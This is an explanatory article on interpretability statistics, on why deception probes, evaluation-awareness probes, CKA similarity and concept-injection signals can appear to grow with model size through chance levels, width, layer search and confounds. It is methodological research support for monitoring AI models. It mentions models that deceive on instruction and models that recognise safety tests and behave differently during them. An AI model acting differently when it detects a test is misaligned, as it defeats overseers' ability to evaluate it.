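# When an interpretability signal appears to grow with model size

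## What it means for an internal signal to grow with model size

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a neural network. Much of it works with signals, which are numbers that researchers compute from a model's internal activity, or from interfering with that activity, and treat as evidence of some property, such as that the model is lying or has recognised a safety test as a test. Researchers often report that a signal grows with model size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In a typical report, a deception detector does no better than guessing in a model with 1 billion parameters but much better in one with 70 billion.

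Two papers from 2025 report this pattern. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 models argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, then trained classifiers to tell the honest arguments from the deceptive ones using only the models' internal activity. The classifiers did no better than chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on the larger models and over 90% on a larger version trained for reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the internal difference between test prompts and ordinary prompts became easier to detect as model size increased, following what they describe as a power law.

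People draw large conclusions from such curves. Chaudhary and colleagues write that theirs allows forecasts of deceptive behaviour in larger future models. Boxo and colleagues envision a monitor like a car's "check engine" light, and they recommend that further work use stronger models. An internal monitor is attractive because deceptive reasoning may show up inside a model even when it leaves no mark on the output, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If the growth is real, it helps monitoring but makes testing less reliable, since a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. But some or all of the growth can come from how the researcher measured the signal. In that case the forecast extends a trend produced by the method, and the monitor may work no better on the next model than on the last.

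### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other tokens and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what it computes from this token's vector alone. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. The vectors that a model computes for each token are its activations, and most of the signals discussed here come from the residual stream at one chosen layer.

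Width, written $d$, is the number of dimensions of the residual stream. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. Depth, written $L$, is the number of layers. Developers usually release models in families of several sizes, and larger models in a family have greater width and depth. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model has 1,152 dimensions and 26 layers, and the 27-billion-parameter model has 5,376 dimensions and 62 layers (Kumar, 2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*). A researcher who moves from the smaller model to the larger one therefore works with vectors that have almost five times as many dimensions, and has more than twice as many layers to search. These differences can change a measurement regardless of what the larger model has learned.

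### The main kinds of signal

The most common signal is the score of a linear probe. A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation vector $h$, forms a weighted sum of its entries and turns the result into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

To build one, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations at some layer, and finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best separate the labels. Boxo and colleagues did this with logistic regression, a standard fitting method. Chaudhary and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the activations over test-like prompts and over prompts that resemble ordinary use, then took the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They repeated this at every layer of every model, scored the probes on 400 prompts from another dataset, and plotted the best layer's result for each model.

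Their metric was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. At 0.8, the probe scores the positive example higher in four out of five such pairs.

A similarity score compares two sets of activations for the same inputs, often from two different models. It is high when inputs with similar activations in one set also have similar activations in the other. Researchers sometimes interpret rising similarity among larger models as a sign that the models are converging on a common way of representing the world.

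Other signals measure how a model's behaviour changes when researchers intervene on its activations, for instance how much more often it refuses a request. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change behaviour. Researchers often compute this vector, $v$, by subtracting the average activation for unwanted behaviour from the average for wanted behaviour. They then replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model writes. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the dose is the size of $\alpha v$ relative to $h$. Unlike a probe score alone, a steering effect is evidence that the direction influences behaviour.

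Concept injection uses the same operation for a different purpose. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the direction of a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The signal is the rate of correct detection, about 20% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at a suitable layer and strength. A model's rate depends on which concepts are tested. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a mean of 38.2% over 500 concepts for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but the model never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90% of the time.

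### Three readings of one rising line

If one of these numbers rises with model size, a reader could conclude that the property is stronger in the larger model, that it is easier to read out, or only that the score is higher. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

To say that a property is stronger in a larger model is to make a claim about the model itself, for example that it deceives more often or recognises tests more reliably. Evidence for such a claim should appear in the model's behaviour or in the effects of an intervention, as well as in a probe. Boxo and colleagues have some behavioural evidence. An automated judge classed 66.5% of the responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, against 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The difference is modest, and it concerns how well a model follows an instruction to deceive rather than whether it deceives without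 being told to.

Ease of readout concerns how a model arranges information. Two models may hold the same information while only one arranges it in a way that suits a linear probe. The probing literature has long mixed the presence of information with its ease of readout. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers take a good probe score as a sign of a representation's quality, readability or extractability, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of a probe as quantifying "easiness to decode".

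Kumar's data show that information can be present in models of every size tested but easier to read in some than in others. Linear probes for instructed deception scored between 0.998 and 1.000 AUROC at all four Gemma 3 sizes, so this measure showed no growth. He then restricted the probe to the single direction along which the activations vary most. The scores became 0.609, 0.661, 0.804 and 0.672 for the models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. With five such directions, they were 0.908, 0.981, 0.938 and 0.990. The share of the distinction that lay along the most prominent directions therefore varied between models, but it did not rise consistently with size.

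A probe can also read information that doesn't affect what the model does. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares probe scores for evaluation awareness with the models' answers when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the highest probe score of the 11 models, 0.873, but its answers were right 50.8% of the time, close to chance, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a lower probe score, 0.756, but answered correctly 77.0% of the time.

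Of the three claims, the plot alone establishes only that the score is higher, and a higher score can mean very little. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama models which sentence had received the stronger injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 30.2% at 1 billion parameters to 41.6% at 3 billion and 44.1% at 8 billion, but stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Both larger models did reach 100% in their best settings, which the averages hide.

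Readers can easily miss the point where a paper moves from reporting a score to claiming a property of the model. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how well a direction in the activations separates two sets of prompts. They conclude that larger models "exhibit stronger abilities to detect evaluation contexts", and in their abstract they extend this to forecasts of deceptive behaviour. Both inferences may be correct, but the rise in the score with model size does not establish either of them.

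### An accounting identity for growth

It helps to write the reported score, $S$, as a sum of four parts:

$$S = P + C + E + I$$

$C$ is the null score, or chance level: what the same procedure gives when no real relationship is present. A researcher can estimate it by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis many times, and the scores from those reruns form a permutation null. $E$ is estimation error, the amount by which a limited and noisy sample moves the above-chance part of the score away from what unlimited data would give. $I$ is whatever the instrument reads besides the property. The instrument here is the entire procedure, including the prompts, the labels, the scoring scale and any baseline (a reference value that the researcher subtracts or divides by). $P$ is the remainder, the property's own contribution to the score. Between a small and a large model, then,

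$$\Delta S = \Delta P + \Delta C + \Delta E + \Delta I$$

The measured difference ($\Delta S$) is by definition the sum of the changes in the property ($\Delta P$), the null score, the estimation error, and what the instrument reads. A plot shows $\Delta S$, but a claim of growth is about $\Delta P$. Researchers can't observe $P$ directly, so they can only estimate or bound the other terms and see what is left. Because $P$ is expressed in units of the score, a rise in it could still reflect either a stronger property or an easier readout, and only evidence from outside the probe can distinguish the two.

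In a hypothetical example, a deception probe scores 0.55 in a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.80 in one with 70 billion.

| Part of the score | 1 billion | 70 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null score | 0.53 | 0.58 | +0.05 |
| Estimation error | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Other things the instrument reads | 0.00 | 0.07 | +0.07 |
| Property | 0.08 | 0.17 | +0.09 |
| Reported AUROC | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |

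In this example, the null scores exceed 0.5 because the researcher reports the best of many layers, and the large model has more of them. The small model often failed to deceive when told to, which left fewer usable examples and produced a poorer probe. The large model writes longer answers when it deceives, so its probe partly detects length. Real growth accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25 increase, a little over a third. The property's contribution still roughly doubled, so dismissing the whole trend because of these three distortions would also be wrong.

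A change in what the score measures is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the score looks the same whatever produced it. Hahami and colleagues found a clear case in concept injection. When they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether it detected an injected thought, injection pushed it towards "yes", but it pushed the model just as far when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was indistinguishable from zero. Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers. A plot of yes/no detection that included both the Llama and Claude models would therefore compare a general lean towards "yes" with something closer to detection.

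The measurement setup can change the score even when the model stays the same. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with three chat templates (the formatting that wraps a prompt), and the default template gave a substantially higher peak score than the other two.

### When measurement hides growth

Each of these distortions can also be negative. Suppose the property again grows by 0.09 between the two invented models, the null score and the instrument's other readings stay fixed, and both probes are trained on the same small number of examples. The wider model's probe has more weights to fit. If it falls 0.09 further short of what unlimited data would allow than the narrower model's probe does, the reported scores are equal and the plot shows no growth.

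Ceilings have a similar effect. Kumar's probe already scored 0.999 at 1 billion parameters, so the score could barely rise in larger models. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, can also lower a measured signal. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. For those models, a low detection rate partly reflects reluctance to answer.

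A signal that falls with model size needs the same scrutiny as one that rises. In the Gemma 2 family, Manek found that the probe score for evaluation awareness dropped from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. That drop alone could mean either that the larger model has less evaluation awareness or that the probe fits it less well. But the models' own answers also became less accurate, falling from 77.0% correct to 50.7%, so a fault in the probe is a less likely explanation. The benchmark could still be at fault, since both measurements used it.

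## Chance scores that rise with model width

Of the four parts of a reported score, the null score is the one researchers can often calculate in advance. They can do this without a trained model, using tables of random numbers with the same shape as the activations. For some measures the null score rises steeply with the width $d$, so among pairs of models with nothing in common, large models score higher than small ones. For other measures the null score doesn't depend on width, so a rising curve needs another explanation.

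### Similarity between unrelated models

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular similarity score that has this problem in a severe form. A researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through two models and puts the activations into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. After subtracting the mean of every column, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

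where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when one model's arrangement of the inputs is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's.

Suppose both tables hold independent isotropic noise, meaning random numbers with the same variance, here 1, in all $d$ dimensions. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. Such a sum averages zero, but its square averages $n$, and with $d^2$ entries the numerator comes to about $nd^2$. In $X^\top X$ the $d$ diagonal entries are sums of squares, each close to $n$, and their squares add up to about $n^2d$. The off-diagonal entries behave like those of $X^\top Y$ and contribute about $nd^2$ more. The two factors in the denominator are the same size, so their product is about $nd^2 + n^2d$, and

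$$\text{CKA}_{\text{null}} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 768 score about 0.43, and two of width 8,192 score about 0.89. It would take about 156,000 inputs to lower the wider pair's score to 0.05.

Chance scores rise with width because random vectors in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular. In the $n \times n$ table of inner products between inputs, each input therefore has a large inner product with itself and relatively small ones with the others. Two unrelated wide models share that pattern, and CKA counts it as agreement. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give a version of the formula for unequal widths and show the bias in real data. They compared brain recordings with the layers of two image-recognition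 networks. CKA rose from layer to layer, but it also rose after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. For magnetoencephalography, one of the two recording methods, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal.

Real activations usually give a lower chance score than isotropic noise, because much of their variation lies along relatively few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, state the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of the inputs:

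$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}_{\text{shuffled}}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X \, \text{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of the activations. The participation ratio (PR) measures the effective number of dimensions. It equals $p$ when the variance is spread evenly over $p$ directions and is zero in all others. Noise of width 8,192, sampled at 1,024 inputs, has a PR of about 909, which again gives a chance score of 0.89. If two real models each had a PR of 50, the chance score would be 0.05 regardless of their widths.

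Width therefore matters only to the extent that it raises the effective dimension, and a model's published size does not determine its chance score. In practice, width does seem to matter. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used the same 1,024 images to compare image models that differed in width but shared a training method. The score that shuffled pairs could reach rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

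Width also inflates the score of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with the number of inputs fixed, CKA approaches 1 as width grows even if the true similarity is low. In their construction, which mixes a shared signal with independent noise, the counting argument above gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx c + (1-c)\,\rho^2, \qquad c = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the true CKA. A true value of 0.25 comes out as 0.57 at width 768 and as 0.92 at width 8,192.

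Debiased CKA removes most of this by leaving out the comparison of each input with itself. Its scores can be negative, and for unrelated data they centre on zero. As a check on its estimator, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased scores for shuffled pairs, using 25,000 inputs and widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The scores are at most 0.00054, while the formula for ordinary CKA allows up to 0.04 and 0.08 at those widths. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding isotropic noise to one representation, or breaking the correspondence between inputs, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

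*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so debiasing can shrink the error but can't eliminate it. The paper proposes a squared distance that researchers can estimate without bias. However, this distance omits CKA's normalisation, so it depends on the overall scale of the activations, which may differ between model sizes. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that when researchers record only a sample of the dimensions, correcting for the sampling of inputs still leaves a bias in CKA's denominator. This bias matters more for brain recordings than for language models, where researchers can record the whole residual stream.

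Some similarity scores avoid the problem by design. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model, then averages the fraction that the two models share. Its chance value is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Chance scores can also fall with width. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for matching linear combinations of the two sets of dimensions, and Gröger and colleagues found that the average match between unrelated data peaks when $d$ is close to $n$ and declines beyond it. A comparison of two wide models on that measure could therefore show a spurious decrease.

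### Probes that can fit any labels

A linear probe has a weight for every dimension, so a wider model gives it more freedom to fit its training examples. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 makes this exact. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments among them) and label each point by tossing a coin. The probability that some linear probe with an offset separates the two labels perfectly is

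$$F(n,d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. For 1,500 prompts there are 1,499 tosses, with an average of 749.5 heads and a standard deviation of 19.4. A width of 512 is 12 standard deviations below the average, so fewer than one labelling in $10^{30}$ is separable. At a width of 2,048, the number of heads cannot exceed $d$, so every labelling is separable. The share of separable labellings rises abruptly between these widths, from 0.6% at width 700 to 99.6% at width 800.

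In the wider model, a probe can reach 100% training accuracy even on meaningless labels, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the signal has grown. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, can lower that accuracy, but the result then depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

Chance accuracy on held-out prompts does not rise with width. If the labels are coin tosses, nothing the probe learned from the training prompts helps it predict the labels of new ones, so its expected accuracy is 50% at every width. With 400 test prompts, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. A wide probe may learn the real labels less well from the same number of examples, but that lowers its score without changing the chance level. Chaudhary and colleagues scored their evaluation-awareness probes on held-out prompts, so width cannot have raised the chance score at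 any single layer, although reporting the best layer could raise it.

Held-out chance can still exceed 50% when the test examples share something with the training examples that a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a control task. They gave every word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed on new sentences by remembering words. Barez and colleagues write the resulting correction as

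$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The correction can change a comparison considerably. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model, on labelling parts of speech. The layers differed only slightly in accuracy but greatly in selectivity.

Researchers still use the method, with controls designed to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates depended on a state's position in the sequence, so a probe could have scored well by inferring the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their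 scores.

Selectivity assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone, which is a problem when comparing models of different sizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this assumption by repeating the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the representation too. If a larger model identifies words more clearly, its control score may rise and its selectivity may fall, even though the property of interest has not weakened. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself because the best solution is to memorise words and guess the most common label for unfamiliar ones, which may be trivial and is unlike real language. Plotting the control score beside the real score is useful, but the difference between them does not measure the property alone.

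### Cosines between directions

Researchers often compare two directions inside a model, such as a probe's weights and a steering vector, by the cosine of the angle between them. For two random directions, the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width. The standard deviation is 0.033 at width 896 and 0.011 at width 8,192, so a cosine of 0.1 is about 3 standard deviations from zero in the smaller model and about 9 in the larger one.

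The choice of measure can make a signal appear to grow or shrink with model width. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1 at widths 896 and 8,192, the cosine is the same at both, but the number of standard deviations from chance triples. A fixed cutoff can have the opposite effect. If a study calls two directions related whenever their cosine exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, about 3 in every 1,000 random pairs qualify at width 896 and practically none at width 8,192, so the number of "related" directions could fall with size through chance alone.

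Here too, the effective dimension matters more than the nominal width. If directions come from activations with a participation ratio of 50, the spread of chance cosines is about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable in a model of any width. Activations also tend to share an offset, which makes their average cosine positive unless the researcher subtracts the offset. A safer way to get a null distribution is to shuffle the labels, rerun the procedure that produced the directions, and record the resulting cosines.

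### Permutation calibration

Formulas like these assume a particular kind of noise and a particular way of preparing the data. Gröger and colleagues replace them with a procedure that estimates the chance score from the activations themselves and works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Choose a significance level $\alpha$, usually 0.05, and compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$ from correctly paired inputs.
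2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input in the first model meets an arbitrary input in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times. Shuffling breaks the pairing but preserves each model's width and effective dimension.
3. Put the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores in one list, sort it from lowest to highest, and take the entry at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. For $K = 200$ this is the 191st of 201 scores.
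4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum $s_{\max}$ stays where it is:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the reported number is the best score across many layers, each shuffle must repeat that search. The shuffled scores also give a p-value, $(1+b)/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one.

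The division in the last step is essential because subtraction alone would make similarity appear to fall sharply with width. The two pairs of models above have a true similarity of 0.25 and raw scores of 0.57 and 0.92. Subtracting their chance scores of 0.43 and 0.89 leaves 0.14 and 0.03. The second difference is smaller because, at width 8,192, the whole range from no relationship to identity lies between 0.89 and 1. Dividing each difference by the size of its range (0.57 and 0.11) returns 0.25 in both cases. Real calibrated scores are slightly lower because $\tau$ is the upper end of the chance distribution, not its average.

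Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated random data with up to 2,048 dimensions and between 128 and 4,096 samples. Raw CKA rose with $d/n$ while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, with both normal and heavy-tailed noise. False positives stayed at or below 5%. When the data shared a real signal, calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA. They recommend at least 200 shuffles because calibrated scores were unstable with fewer than about 50.

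### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

The best-known claim to be re-examined in this way is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some models learn from text and others from images. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

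Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 images and their captions. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs, and took the best match over all layers of each pair, as Huh and colleagues had done. They then measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with language-model capability, before and after calibration.

| Similarity measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
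|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that the overall geometry, which CKA measures, also converges. The neighbour result holds after calibration, as expected, since that measure's chance score is about 0.01 at every width.

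The CKA result is harder to interpret. Debiased CKA has a chance score of zero for any single pair of layers, yet its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before calibration, so width inflation at individual layers explains only part of the original trend. The rest disappeared when Gröger and colleagues calibrated the search over layers. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. They find that at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibrated CKA still trends in the same direction with language-model size. Whether overall geometry converges is still an open question. There is less doubt that some similarity exists, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but significant scores at every size don't show whether similarity grows.

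*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, asks whether "local" and "global" were the right categories. It points out that nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all inputs and uses the distances. The researchers therefore added a measure that covers the whole dataset without using exact distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects every input, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this tree overlap generally rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

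You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. Under a moderate penalty, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%; under a strict penalty, both kept less than 6%. A harder criterion inevitably lowers the scores. The flatter rise with capability, seen in both measures, is more informative. It suggests that models increasingly agree about which inputs belong together but agree much less about how far apart those inputs are.

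The evidence that this agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods is weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those the two models' trees share, so tree overlap mostly repeats the neighbour measure. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with model size.

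### Projecting to a common dimension

A researcher can remove the difference in width before measuring, rather than correct for it afterward. Projecting every model's activations onto, say, 256 dimensions gives each probe the same number of weights and each similarity score the same upper limit on its effective dimension. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is similar in that it keeps only the leading directions of each model and runs CCA on them. Gröger and colleagues found that SVCCA's chance score hardly changes with width.

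Projection may discard the directions that carry the property. Kumar's deception probes scored much lower when he restricted them to the most prominent direction, and the size of the drop differed between model sizes. Also, 256 dimensions in one model may not hold as many effective dimensions as 256 in another. Calibration was still needed after projection in the Platonic re-analysis, where SVCCA's raw scores rose with capability but the trend disappeared once Gröger and colleagues calibrated them.

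### Limits of shuffling

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled units are exchangeable, meaning that without a real relationship any pairing would be as likely as any other. Clustered samples violate this condition. Suppose a test set of 400 prompts consists of 40 questions in 10 paraphrases each, with one label per question. If a probe treats all paraphrases of a question alike, the test contains only 40 independent results, and chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. Shuffling the 400 labels one by one gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. An accuracy of 58% is therefore about 1 standard deviation above chance, but this shuffle would make it appear to be more than 3.

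In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations, which shuffle either whole clusters or items within each cluster. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of entire sequences as a control on three tasks in which a probe tracks a changing state through a sequence. This kept neighbouring labels together, and control accuracy remained within 0.003 of chance on all three tasks. The right unit to shuffle is not always obvious, since prompts can share a template, a topic or an author.

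Shuffling the labels also doesn't correct for confounds. A deception probe that actually detects answer length will score well above its permutation null, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with deception. If the difference in length between deceptive and honest answers is greater in larger models, the calibrated score will still grow with model size.

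## Choosing the best layer when larger models have more layers

Calibrating a single score assumes that the researcher knew in advance which layer to measure. Nobody can predict which layer will hold the information, so most researchers score every layer and report the best one. Chaudhary and colleagues did this, following the method of *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). That paper also reported best layers, with AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 for six probes at layers ranging from 23 to 71.

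The best of many noisy scores tends to be high even when every layer is at chance. Larger models usually have more layers, so their best score is more likely to be high by luck.

### How fast the chance maximum rises

Suppose a study tries $M$ options, and without any real signal each score has the same mean $\mu$ and a random spread of about $\sigma$. More exactly, suppose the probability that a given score exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores does so is then at most $M$ times as large. That product falls below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, so the maximum rarely lies far beyond this point. From this argument Gröger and colleagues derive a bound on the expected maximum:

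$$\mathbb{E}[\text{max}] \le \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and 3 is large enough. The bound holds whether or not the options are independent.

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from 26 layers to 80 triples $M$ but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 16%. The spread $\sigma$ multiplies the whole term, so picking the best of a few noisy scores can inflate the result more than picking the best of many precise ones.

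$M$ is the number of combinations the researcher tried before choosing which result to report. If a study tests 26 layers, five token positions and four strengths of regularisation, $M$ is 520. In a concept-injection experiment that tests ten injection strengths at each of 26 layers, $M$ is 260. A similarity study that searches all pairs of layers has $M = L_A L_B$, which is 676 for two 26-layer models and 6,400 for two 80-layer models.

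### A worked example with 400 prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek tested their probes on the same benchmark, which has 200 prompts of each kind. When a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{401}{12 \times 200 \times 200}} \approx 0.029$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative items. The next table gives the expected distance of the best score from 0.5 when there is no signal and all options are independent. The last row covers a search over attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. It assumes 8 heads per layer in the smaller model and 64 in the larger.

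| What the researcher searches | Options, 26 layers | Options, 80 layers | Best distance, 26 layers | Best distance, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed in advance | 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| All layers | 26 | 80 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Layers, 5 positions, 4 regularisation strengths | 520 | 1,600 | 0.094 | 0.103 |
| All attention heads | 208 | 5,120 | 0.086 | 0.111 |

Searching over layers therefore adds about 0.01 more to the larger model's score than to the smaller one's. That could create a small trend across a family of models, but it can't explain a jump from 0.55 to 0.80. Trying more positions and regularisation strengths raises the chance score at both sizes but doesn't widen the gap between them. The gap grows when the search expands with model size, as it does for attention heads, but only to about 0.025.

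The null score of the hypothetical deception probe introduced earlier rose by 0.05. The choice of layer alone would produce a rise that large only if the test set shrank to about a dozen items of each kind.

Selecting the best layer matters more when judging whether a weak score differs from chance. Manek's best AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which has 46 layers, was 0.586. That is 3 standard errors from chance, which would be convincing if the layer had been fixed in advance. But if the 46 layers were independent, noise alone would produce a score at least this far from chance, in either direction, in about one search in eight. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports a best score of 0.816 for one of its probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is far too high to explain this way.

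Evaluation awareness can also rise with model size in measurements that don't involve choosing a layer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. The models' AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Layer selection can't have produced this rise, because the study measured the models' answers rather than their activations. For the same reason, the finding doesn't validate any probe result.

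Choosing the best layer can also hide growth. Suppose a small model has no signal, while a large one has a layer whose true score is 0.20 above chance, far higher than any other layer's. The small model's best layer will still score about 0.066 away from chance by luck. Selection adds almost nothing to the large model's score, because no other layer is close enough to overtake the best one. The plot then shows growth of about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

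### Why correlated layers reduce the inflation

The layers of a real model are far from independent. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so adjacent layers have similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing the best of 80 layers therefore inflates the score by chance less than choosing the best of 80 independent probes would.

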